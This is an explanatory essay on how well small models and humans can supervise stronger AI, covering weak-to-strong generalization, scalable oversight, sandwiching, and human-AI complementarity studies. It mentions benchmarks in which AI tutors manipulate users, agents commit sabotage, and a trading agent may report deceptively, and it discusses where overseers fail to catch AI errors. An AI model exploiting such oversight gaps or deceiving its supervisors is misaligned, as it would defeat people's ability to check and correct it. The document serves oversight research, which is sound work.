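# Small models versus humans as overseers of stronger AI: uniform weakness and uneven strengths

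## Small models as stand-ins for human overseers

Human oversight of AI means that people judge what an AI system produces and use those judgements to train or check the system. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human evaluators rate a model's answers, and training then makes highly rated behaviour more likely and poorly rated behaviour less likely. This works as long as the evaluators can tell a good answer from a bad one, but they sometimes can't when the system is better at the task than they are. That situation is hard to study because researchers need a supervisor who is clearly weaker than the system and a way to know afterwards whether the supervision worked.

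One solution is to use a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman system. Researchers train the larger model on the small model's judgements and measure how well it performs. These experiments are quick and cheap, but it is harder to say how far their results apply to people, because a person is not simply a less capable copy of an AI model.

### When people cannot judge the output

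The usual example is code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagined an assistant that gives its user a million lines of extremely complicated code. The user would want to know whether the code does what they asked for, whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly, and whether the code is safe to run. Nobody can read that much code closely, and if it is complicated enough, more reading time may not help. RLHF would still train the model on human judgements of these questions. If evaluators approve code they have misunderstood, training reinforces whatever made the code look acceptable to them. Burns and colleagues say, more cautiously, that it is unclear how a model trained this way would behave in cases its supervisors could not assess.

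This was a thought experiment in 2023, but it is less of one now. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. About 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Nearly half said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code that those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, so the figures should be treated with some caution, and the survey measured engineers' confidence in their understanding rather than the understanding itself. Still, the answers suggest that reviewers have too much code to read and, separately, that they do not fully understand what they read.

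### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems that may outperform them at the task being judged. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares an older and a newer definition of the term. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. By 2022, it meant the problem of supervising AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The newer meaning seems to have replaced the older one, since the same paper reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code. It also reports no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

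In the newer wording, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), the supervisors are plainly people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines scalable oversight more loosely, as techniques that may allow less capable systems to oversee more capable ones. The choice of words may not mean much, and the document also discusses human error. But under this definition, an experiment with no people in it counts as research on scalable oversight.

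The methods mostly work by helping the overseer. A second model may criticise the first one's work to give a person specific faults to look into, or a model may break a hard problem into pieces small enough for a person to judge. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Most of these proposals depend on the hope that judging an answer is easier than producing it, just as following a proof can be easier than finding one.

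Oversight methods are hard to test because if nobody can judge a model's output, nobody can say whether a method succeeded. Sandwiching gets around this by choosing tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Bowman and colleagues took the idea from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, using any method they like except getting help from the experts or using anything the experts have already written. When the non-experts are convinced they have succeeded, the experts check the work.

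Cotra's example was medical advice. A large language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, but also a great deal of outdated or debunked research and social media posts about health. People with no medical training would try to get the model to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. They might ask it the same question in many different ways and accept an answer only if it stayed the same and came with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. Clinicians would then compare the resulting model with one they had carefully supervised themselves. If the non-experts had fallen short, the researchers would change the method and run the exercise again. The goal is a method dependable enough for non-experts to succeed the first time without correction, because no experts would be available to correct their supervision of a truly superhuman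 system.

In a first trial of sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with an answer key and let participants only chat with an unreliable model. Participants who questioned the model still scored higher than the model did alone or than they did unaided. The main strength of sandwiching is that the weak overseer is a human, but relying on human participants also makes it slow.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

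Burns and colleagues replaced the human overseers with small models but kept the gap in ability between the overseer and the stronger model. They also changed the goal. As Ansh explains in a post on the forum LessWrong, scalable oversight tries to strengthen the overseer until the supervision is better than the system being supervised. The alternative, which Burns and colleagues pursued, is to leave the overseer weak and try to get the stronger model to learn the right thing from flawed labels (a label is the supervisor's verdict on one item). When the stronger model outperforms the supervisor whose labels trained it, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

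A strong model could outperform the weaker supervisor whose labels it learns from, because it may have already acquired most of the relevant abilities in pretraining, its initial training on an enormous body of text. For example, a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether a piece of code follows the user's instructions. The labels then only need to indicate which of the model's many skills the researchers want, and labels with a fair number of errors may be good enough for that. However, the model might instead just learn to reproduce the supervisor's answers, mistakes included.

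The experiment shows how far this hope is justified. Suppose the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct.

1. The researchers split the questions into two halves and train a small model on the first half, using the correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The small model labels the second half, which it has not seen before. It gives each item a probability, such as a 70% chance that the answer is correct, and nobody repairs its mistakes.
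3. The researchers train a large model on the second half with the small model's labels in place of the correct ones. This is the strong student.
4. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the ceiling, meaning what the large model can do with perfect supervision.
5. They test the weak supervisor, the strong student and the ceiling model on fresh questions and score all of them against the correct answers.

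The weak supervisor in this procedure is weak only because it is small. It learns from correct answers, just as the ceiling model does. Its only role is to give each item one label before the student's training begins, and it never sees the student's work.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took roughly ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. They ran the procedure on 22 language datasets covering topics such as ethics and commonsense reasoning, on chess puzzles, and on reward modeling. A reward model is the part of RLHF that predicts which of two chatbot answers a human rater would prefer. The rater's actual choice counts as the correct answer, so humans provide the answers in this task, but a small model does the supervising.

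To compare results across tasks, the researchers calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between weak supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 84%, the student has gained 12 of a possible 24 points, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 1 when training on weak labels works as well as training on correct ones, 0 when the student only matches its supervisor, and negative when the student does worse.

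Two properties of PGR matter when applying it to people. Because it is a ratio, it becomes more sensitive to small changes in the student's score as the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinks. With a ceiling at 84%, one extra percentage point for the student adds about 0.04 to the PGR if the supervisor is at 60%, but 0.25 if the supervisor is at 80%. PGR also requires correct labels, both to train the ceiling model and to score the test. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that these labels don't exist for tasks no human can evaluate. Researchers can therefore use PGR to measure how a method performs in experiments with known answers, but not on the tasks those experiments are meant to represent.

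The 2023 results were mixed. When Burns and colleagues simply trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was about 25%, but changing the training objective to reward the student for confidence in its own predictions raised it to nearly 80%. OpenAI's summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), placed the resulting model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in performance. On reward modeling, plain training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, but that researchers could make progress with fairly simple methods.

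The confidence term deserves a closer look, because it embodies an assumption about the supervisor. In ordinary training, the model's loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) measures how far its prediction lies from the label. Burns and colleagues replaced this with a weighted sum:

loss = (1 − α) × (distance from the weak label) + α × (distance from the student's own yes-or-no guess)

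The weight α on the student's own guess rises from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. At 0.75, the student's guess counts three times as much as the supervisor's label. This makes sense if the supervisor is worse than the student at nearly everything, since most disagreements will then be the supervisor's mistakes. But where the supervisor is right and the student is confidently wrong, the added term pushes the student away from the correct answer. Such cases may be rare when the supervisor is a small model but could be more common when it is a person.

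Later work has improved on these figures by a wide margin. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that predicts which of the weak supervisor's labels are correct and uses those predictions to filter the training data. On world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, the students did as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better training methods, which reached a PGR of 0.97 on a dataset of chat preferences. The 2023 figures are therefore not the limit of what weak labels can do. But the weak supervisor in both studies is still a model, and the method in *Trust Functions* depends on this because it makes its predictions from the supervisor's hidden states, the network's internal activations as it produces a label. Researchers have no such access to a human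 rater and would need a substitute, perhaps the rater's stated confidence or record on similar items.

### Why models took the place of people

Burns and colleagues gave several reasons for leaving human participants out of their experiments. Experiments without people take much less time, so researchers can test more ideas. They can pair any weak model with any strong one, which keeps costs down because neither has to be the latest and most expensive system. They can also widen the gap between supervisor and student step by step and see how the results change, whereas they can't adjust human ability in this way. The procedure works for any task with an answer key, and a method that succeeds might be useful right away, since it would make today's models easier to train with less human labour.

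Small models can supply far more labels than human participants. In their sandwiching trial, Bowman and colleagues used five participants and a sample of 100 questions per task. For the chess puzzles alone, Burns and colleagues had a small model label 50,000 positions. Training a large model takes many labels, and hiring people to produce that many for every pairing of supervisor and student would have been impractical. OpenAI also released its code and launched a $10 million grants programme for outside researchers working on the alignment of superhuman AI, with a particular interest in this line of work. A graduate student with modest computing resources could do this research without recruiting participants.

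Another reason the small model only supplied labels is that, as Ansh points out, a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 is far too weak for scalable oversight techniques to work at all. A supervisor must be able to follow basic instructions to cross-examine a stronger model or judge a debate. Researchers at the time could hardly have both a very large gap between supervisor and student and a supervisor able to take part in a conversation, and Burns and colleagues chose the large gap. Ansh suggests using a weaker language model as a proxy for the human in sandwiching-style tests too, provided that only the proxy may train on correct labels.

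Jan Leike, a co-author of the 2023 paper, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that small models provided the supervision for the time being, but that the eventual aim was to use human supervision. The 2023 paper names two disanalogies between its experiment and the real problem. The first, imitation saliency, is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. The second, pretraining leakage, is that GPT-4's pretraining text already contained human-level performance on many of the test tasks, whereas superhuman abilities may not appear in any text. Either one could make the results look better than they should.

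Both of these concern what the strong model can imitate and what it has read, but the supervisor differs too. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that weak models may make different kinds of errors from people, and they proposed having third graders label data for the strongest available model to see whether the results look similar. A nine-year-old is a weak supervisor, but not in the same way as a small language model. The models in the 2023 experiments shared a general architecture and a pretraining dataset, so the supervisor had little to draw on that its student lacked, whereas people learn from other sources. Leike remarked that models' skills always differ considerably from humans'. His example was GPT-4, which would beat anyone at a trivia quiz but lose to most educated people at arithmetic. The example is dated, but the general point may still hold. A person can also do more than provide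 labels. A programmer who finds a piece of code suspicious can ask the model what a function is for, run the program on an awkward input, and withdraw an earlier approval.

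## Uniformly weaker supervisors and uneven human strengths

A supervisor can be weaker than the AI it oversees in at least three senses. It might have a lower average score, score lower on every kind of task, or be less reliable on every single item, so that there is no question on which anyone should trust its answer over the AI's. The distinction matters because a small model supervising a large one comes close to being weaker in all three senses, while a person may not.

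Let s(i) be the probability that the supervisor gets item i right, and a(i) the probability that the AI does.

- Average score: the mean of s(i) over all items is lower than the mean of a(i).
- Kind of task: the same is true within each kind of task taken separately.
- Single item: s(i) is no higher than a(i) on any item.

A uniformly weaker supervisor has no kind of task, and almost no individual item, on which it beats the model it supervises. The definition says "almost" because real pairs of models would fail a stricter test. A supervisor that never beats the model on an item can't beat it on a kind of task or on average either, but one that is weaker on average may still do better on some items and even whole kinds of task. Burns and colleagues scored their models by average accuracy on each dataset, which shows how the models compare on kinds of task but not on single items.

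### When a smaller model is right and a larger one wrong

Counting the items that only the small model gets right is a badly misleading way to look for exceptions, because most of them could be luck. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) compared different sizes of BERT, an early language model, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The largest version was wrong and the next largest right on 4.5% of items. But two copies of a single version, trained identically except for the random seed, disagreed on about 8% of items, even though their overall accuracy was nearly identical.

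To get around this, Zhong and colleagues pretrained each size ten times and trained each of those copies on the task five times. They estimated s(i) or a(i) as the share of the 50 runs that got item i right. They then sorted small and large models into two equally mixed groups, so that any difference between the groups had to be noise, and subtracted that noise from the differences between sizes. The largest model was still worse than the smallest on at least 1–4% of items, depending on the task, although its overall accuracy was 2–10 points higher. Some, but not all, of these items had wrong labels. The researchers found no pattern in the correctly labelled ones, which suggests that nobody could have predicted when to trust the small model.

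A small model is a counterexample to uniform weakness only if it is right more often than the large model over repeated training runs, so one correct answer is not enough. Small models can also give correct answers for bad reasons. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), 50–69% of the correct answers from three models with seven or eight billion parameters came with flawed reasoning, by the paper's own measure. Such an answer is as good a label as any other correct answer, but it gives less reason to expect the model to be right on the next question of the same kind.

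Tasks on which larger models do worse are a more serious problem for the definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of hindsight neglect, a test in which a model must say whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 is a bad one, even if the player happens to win. The prompt contains solved examples with correct but misleading answers, and the model then faces a bet whose outcome doesn't match its expected value. Small models score at about chance, and larger ones score below it. The small models do better only because they haven't picked up the misleading pattern, and they would still be useless as supervisors because labels at chance level carry no information.

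That test was designed to trip up large models, but similar reversals occur on ordinary benchmarks. *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models that answer questions about images. Within each of four model families, it compared every smaller model with every larger one on each category of question. The smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. On one set of 150 jigsaw puzzles, a model with four billion parameters beat a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family by 22 percentage points. Many of the 375 cases could be due to chance, since only 133 are statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. But 13 categories recurred in at least three of the four families, which is hard to explain by chance or by one company's training methods.

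Some of the small models' lead also depends on how researchers prompt the models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) found that small language models outscored large ones on 7.7% of 1,485 benchmark problems. In follow-up tests on those problems, the small models led by 44 points, but asking for brief answers cut the lead to 15 points and put the large models ahead on the mathematics and science benchmarks. The large models apparently had the ability to solve these problems but introduced mistakes by elaborating too much.

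Small models are almost uniformly weaker than large ones. The exceptions are a few percent of items or task categories, and some of those disappear with repeated runs or a better prompt.

A person can score below the AI on every benchmark without being a uniformly weaker supervisor. If they tend to make mistakes on different questions from the AI, their answer may be the better one on many of them, and a table of benchmark scores would not show this.

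### The jagged profile

People may also be better than AI at entire kinds of task. AI has a jagged profile if it is far ahead of people on some tasks and behind them on others, even tasks that look alike. The phrase goes back to *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), in which 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group did realistic work, some of them with access to GPT-4. On 18 tasks in developing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster and produced much better results than those without it. On a business problem the researchers had picked because GPT-4 would handle it badly, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the correct answer. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

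Dell'Acqua and colleagues drew their frontier between tasks on which AI helped people and tasks on which it hurt them. This isn't quite a comparison of AI with people, but GPT-4 could hardly have lowered the consultants' accuracy unless its answers were worse than what they would have worked out alone. The researchers looked specifically for a task outside the frontier, so their result shows that such tasks existed in spring 2023, but not how common they were or whether today's models would fail at the same one. For oversight, the most important part of the idea is probably that the frontier is hard to see. An overseer who is better than the AI at some tasks gains little from that if they can't tell those tasks from the ones where the AI is better.

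Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, which seems to count against the view that AI is very uneven. Several studies have looked for the single factor, a weighted combination of benchmark scores, that accounts for the most variation between models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one such factor accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. The figure was 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), where up to three factors stood out from noise, and only about half in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. These studies used different models, benchmarks and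 methods, so the spread is not surprising. Epoch AI also calculated how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models, and found a median correlation of 0.73 overall and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories.

These findings are good evidence that one AI model can be weaker than another on roughly all tasks. But they are very little help in comparing AI with people, partly because no people took the tests, and partly because the analysis measures only how far each model is above or below the average model on each benchmark. It therefore cannot detect a weakness that all models share. If every model were brilliant at trivia and hopeless at arithmetic, and the better models were slightly better at both, the analysis would find one dominant factor, even though any schoolchild could beat all of the models at arithmetic. So a single factor can explain most of the differences among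 models even if their strengths are very uneven relative to people's.

It is also unclear why the factor is so dominant. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. One deep ability may improve a model at everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. The data give slight support to the latter, since a weak second factor separated Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at agentic tasks but less good at vision and advanced mathematics, from the rest. Krakauer also found that the main factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% once models trained for extended reasoning appeared. The 64% figure is based on only four models, so the drop may mean nothing. If the trend is real, though, small specialised models could become less uniformly weak than those used in weak-to-strong experiments so far.

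### Opportunity and risk

Average scores cannot distinguish a supervisor who makes the AI's mistakes and more besides from one who makes different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use two quantities that can:

opportunity = share of items where the supervisor is right and the AI is wrong

risk = share of items where the supervisor is wrong and the AI is right

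The difference in accuracy between the AI and the supervisor always equals risk minus opportunity. A 20-point gap could mean 20% risk and no opportunity, or 30% risk and 10% opportunity.

Suppose the AI is right on 800 of 1,000 items, and two supervisors are each right on 600. Supervisor A is right only where the AI is also right. Supervisor B is right on 500 of the 800 items that the AI gets right and on 100 of the 200 that it gets wrong.

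| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right where the AI is right (of 800) | 600 | 500 |
| Right where the AI is wrong (of 200) | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Opportunity | 0% | 10% |
| Risk | 20% | 30% |
| Accuracy with perfect selection | 80% | 90% |

Perfect selection means taking the correct answer whenever either the AI or the supervisor has it. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, and its gain over the more accurate of the two is the smaller of opportunity and risk. Perfect selection with Supervisor B could halve the AI's errors, but with Supervisor A it would not reduce them.

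Perfect selection requires someone to know who is right on each item, and if anyone knew that, there would be no oversight problem. On 400 items, exactly one of Supervisor B and the AI is right, and on 300 of those it is the AI. Someone who knows nothing else should therefore side with the AI every time, which loses all 100 of Supervisor B's corrections. The confidence term that Burns and colleagues added to training also favors the AI, which can only help when the supervisor is Supervisor A.

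Even a coin flip can produce an opportunity of 10%. If the items are yes-or-no questions, a coin would be right on about 100 of the AI's 200 errors, so perfect selection between the AI and the coin would also reach 90% accuracy. A supervisor with 60% accuracy whose mistakes were independent of the AI's would be right on about 120 of those errors, more than Supervisor B gets right. An opportunity is useful only if something indicates which items belong to it, such as the supervisor's confidence or reasons.

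For this reason, it helps to compare the overlap in errors with what chance would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two parties agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. Parties with accuracies of 80% and 60% and unrelated errors would agree on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of items. Supervisor A agrees with the AI on 80% of items, which gives an error consistency of 0.55. Supervisor B agrees on 60%, which gives 0.09, close to the zero expected from unrelated errors. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

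Goel and colleagues also repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 of the datasets that Burns and colleagues had used, and the small supervisors looked much more like Supervisor A. The supervisors averaged about 79% accuracy, and the large models trained on correct answers averaged about 86%. Counting every item that either model got right would raise the total to about 89%, so the supervisors could add at most about 3 points. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, they could have added about 11. Even the 3 points may be too high, because Goel and colleagues did not separate real differences between models from the run-to-run noise that Zhong and colleagues found.

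### Three human advantages

People might be better supervisors than a small model of the same accuracy for three quite different reasons.

One advantage a person may have over the AI is greater skill at some kind of task, such as noticing that a plan would never work in a particular office. A jagged profile implies this kind of skill. It is the easiest advantage to use, because everyone can judge from the person's track record on that kind of task when to listen to them.

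A person may also make different errors from the AI without being better at anything, and Supervisor B could be an example. People and models learn from different experiences, so they are unlikely to fail on exactly the same items. But this advantage is harder to use than skill because the category of a task doesn't identify the items on which the person is right. The opportunity also can't exceed the AI's error rate, so even a perfect supervisor has an opportunity of only 1% when the AI is right 99% of the time.

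People also set the goals that the AI is supposed to meet. If a user asks for a shorter report and the AI thinks a longer one would be better, the user isn't making a mistake about report length. The right answer to questions like this depends only on what people want, so the AI can't be right where everyone it serves is wrong. People can still misjudge whether they got what they wanted, as when someone approves code they have misunderstood.

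Weak-to-strong experiments mostly leave this last advantage out. The small model has no wishes of its own and learns the goal from correct labels. In reward modeling, human raters supply the answer key, so if they had supervised the large model directly, they would have been the ceiling and not the weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues' poor results on this task are evidence about a small model's bad copies of human preferences, and it is not obvious that we can learn much from them about the preferences themselves.

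### Two arguments about small-model results

There is an argument that experiments with small models make human oversight look worse than it is, and another that they make it look better. The first argument is as follows.

1. People have strengths that are independent of the AI's, and small models have hardly any.
2. These strengths will persist when AI is better than people overall.
3. Overseers who can question the AI, run tests and revise their judgements can put these strengths to use.

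Conclusion: human overseers can achieve more than small-model labelers of similar accuracy.

The evidence on premise 1 concerns how much errors overlap. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of people and an AI model were less correlated (0.41) than those of two AI models (0.60). Goel and colleagues found that the student model gained more from training on tasks where its errors were less similar to the supervisor's. This relationship was weaker but still held after they accounted for the difference in accuracy. The argument depends on this relationship, but they tested it only with models as supervisors.

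To test premise 2, researchers would want to compare people with successive generations of AI. Shi and colleagues say their experiments don't establish what happens with superhuman systems. Goel and colleagues found across 130 models that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, even when they compared only models from different developers. This is a reason to expect less from AI supervisors in future, but it doesn't show whether people's mistakes will stay different from those of AI models.

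The evidence is mixed for premise 3, which is about what happens when people work with the AI. The sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues supports it, but in the study by Shi and colleagues, raters with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors than unassisted raters did.

The argument also assumes that training passes good human judgements on to the AI. Goel and colleagues looked at items that the small supervisor got right and the large model trained on correct answers got wrong. The student was right on only 42% of them, and some of that 42% may again be noise rather than anything the student learned from its supervisor. Human strengths would not help much if training mostly discarded them.

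The opposite case, that small-model experiments overstate what human overseers can achieve, has three premises as well.

4. Human errors are easier for a strong model to copy than a small model's errors.
5. The experiments make it too easy to draw out what the strong model already knows.
6. People can be misled by the AI they are judging.

Conclusion: human overseers of superhuman AI will achieve less than the small-model results suggest.

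Premises 4 and 5 are the disanalogies that Burns and colleagues called imitation saliency and pretraining leakage. Premise 4 rests on the fact that large models learn from text written by people, which contains many human misconceptions but few records of small models' mistakes. Experiments that train students on different kinds of mistakes and check which ones they copy give direct evidence about it. To test premise 5, researchers would need tasks that the student can do but whose solutions did not appear in its pretraining text. Premise 5 does not depend on who the supervisor is, so if it is true, the same experiments would look too favourable even with people providing the labels.

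Premise 6 draws on the other half of the result from Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which consultants did worse because they had access to GPT-4. The assisted raters in the study by Shi and colleagues also support this premise. The standard weak-to-strong experiment can't show this kind of failure, because the student has no chance to persuade its supervisor.

All six premises can be true together. Premises 3 and 6 even depend on the same conversations, because an overseer who can question the AI also has to listen to its replies. Human errors can be unlike the AI's (premise 1) and the AI can still copy them (premise 4), because a model can be good at predicting a mistake that it would never make itself. For example, it may correctly identify a common belief about history as false and also predict that most people would mark it as true.

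## How often people are right when AI is wrong

To measure how often people could correct an AI, researchers must have people and the AI answer the same questions separately, then score both against an answer key. Three studies have done this since October 2025. Rishub Jain led or co-led all three, and all three recruited their raters through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, so they are less independent than studies by three separate teams would be.

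### Fact-checking a chatbot

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI judge whether 1,918 individual sentences were accurate. The sentences came from answers Google's Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and were not chosen for difficulty. The majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers served as the answer key. The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and reasoned its way to a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

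The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, individual raters on 75.1%, and a majority vote of five or six raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, the human majority did better, scoring 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest was more accurate than either alone, at 89.3%.

That gain amounts to about 30 sentences. The researchers picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to score the result, which probably inflates the gain a little. However, a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI.

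The researchers then tested whether the AI could help raters with the 280 sentences it was unsure about. They compared one unassisted group with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's output. Unassisted individuals scored 67.3%. Only the group that saw the AI's search results together with the quotations it had selected scored significantly higher, at 73.3%.

Raters who saw everything except the AI's confidence score, including its verdict and reasoning, were right on 86% of the sentences that the AI judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations improved to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't get worse where it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). This makes sense because a rater who reads a quotation still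 has to work out whether it supports the sentence, whereas a rater who sees a verdict can simply accept it.

When Jain and colleagues collected enough of these evidence-assisted ratings for a majority vote, the combination of people and AI reached 91.3% accuracy. Practice may explain some of this result, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individuals without assistance scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and showing raters the quotations no longer improved accuracy. In that round, showing raters the full output, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. Paying a bonus for accuracy did not stop raters from following wrong verdicts.

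### Nine sources of questions

Fact-checking might be an unusually good task for people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared 420 people with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 1,886 items from nine sources. Three to five people answered each item, and the AI's answer was the most common of 20 attempts. The researchers used 40% of the items to tune their methods and the rest to test them.

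| Task | Test items | People (majority vote) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search: facts to look up online | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY: questions about long texts | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench: reasoning puzzles | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam: expert-level academic questions | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% |
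| Hidden Agenda: spotting a manipulative AI tutor | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena: spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies: spotting an AI that defends false answers | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified: short factual questions | 180 | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| All except SimpleQA | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% |

People did better than the AI only on Hidden Agenda. In these conversations, an AI tutor may be trying to get its user to click a suspicious link, run unknown code or find out a researcher's email address, and the rater judges whether the tutor's behaviour is suspicious. People led by a single transcript (50 out of 60 correct, against 49 for the AI), and individual raters scored 77.8%, which is lower than the AI. So this is very weak evidence that people are better at the task.

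People and GPT-5-mini failed on different transcripts. The transcripts that only people judged correctly involved social manipulation, such as a tutor steering the conversation towards the researcher's email address, while those that only GPT-5-mini judged correctly involved technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as learning material. Xu and colleagues saw something similar in SHADE-Arena, where people noticed signs of everyday fraud and the AI flagged payments that did not match the instructions. These patterns are based on very few transcripts.

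Across all tasks except SimpleQA, people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 8.9% of items. This share is the opportunity defined earlier, and it amounts to somewhat less than a third of the AI's errors. If the errors of people and the AI had been unrelated within each task, the accuracies in the table would imply an opportunity of about 12%, so people tended to fail on the same items as the AI. The study's rules may have contributed. Raters could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively, and a rater who consults a chatbot may pick up its mistakes.

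The best method of choosing between the human's answer and the AI's reached 69.3% accuracy, just 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone. The difference is four items out of 952, three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. By the researchers' estimate, the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't distinguish a tiny benefit from none. But a benefit anywhere near the full 8.9 points looks very unlikely with these methods.

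### Safety tasks

The study by Shi and colleagues is the largest of the three, with 3,957 items from eight datasets. Most of them are close to what an overseer of AI might do. Raters decided whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Other items tested cultural knowledge, reasoning and fact-finding. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, three per item in each of three conditions (no help and two kinds of AI assistance). The three raters' most common answer counted as the answer of a human committee.

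Unassisted committees were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. Always picking the correct answer when either had it would therefore give 78.0% accuracy. Results were similar for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was wrong on 13.2% of items where the committee was right. Although Gemini was slightly more accurate than the committees overall, the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

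Some of the cases where people were right and Sonnet was wrong form clear patterns. On one group of robot tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. In a set of reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips, people correctly judged 31 honest reports that Sonnet called deceptive, while Sonnet was right and people were wrong only twice.

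These numbers could reflect people's greater willingness to refuse instructions rather than better insight. People refused 15 safe robot tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people rightly accepted. If Sonnet had been told to be more cautious with robots, it might have caught many of the 48 unsafe tasks without human help.

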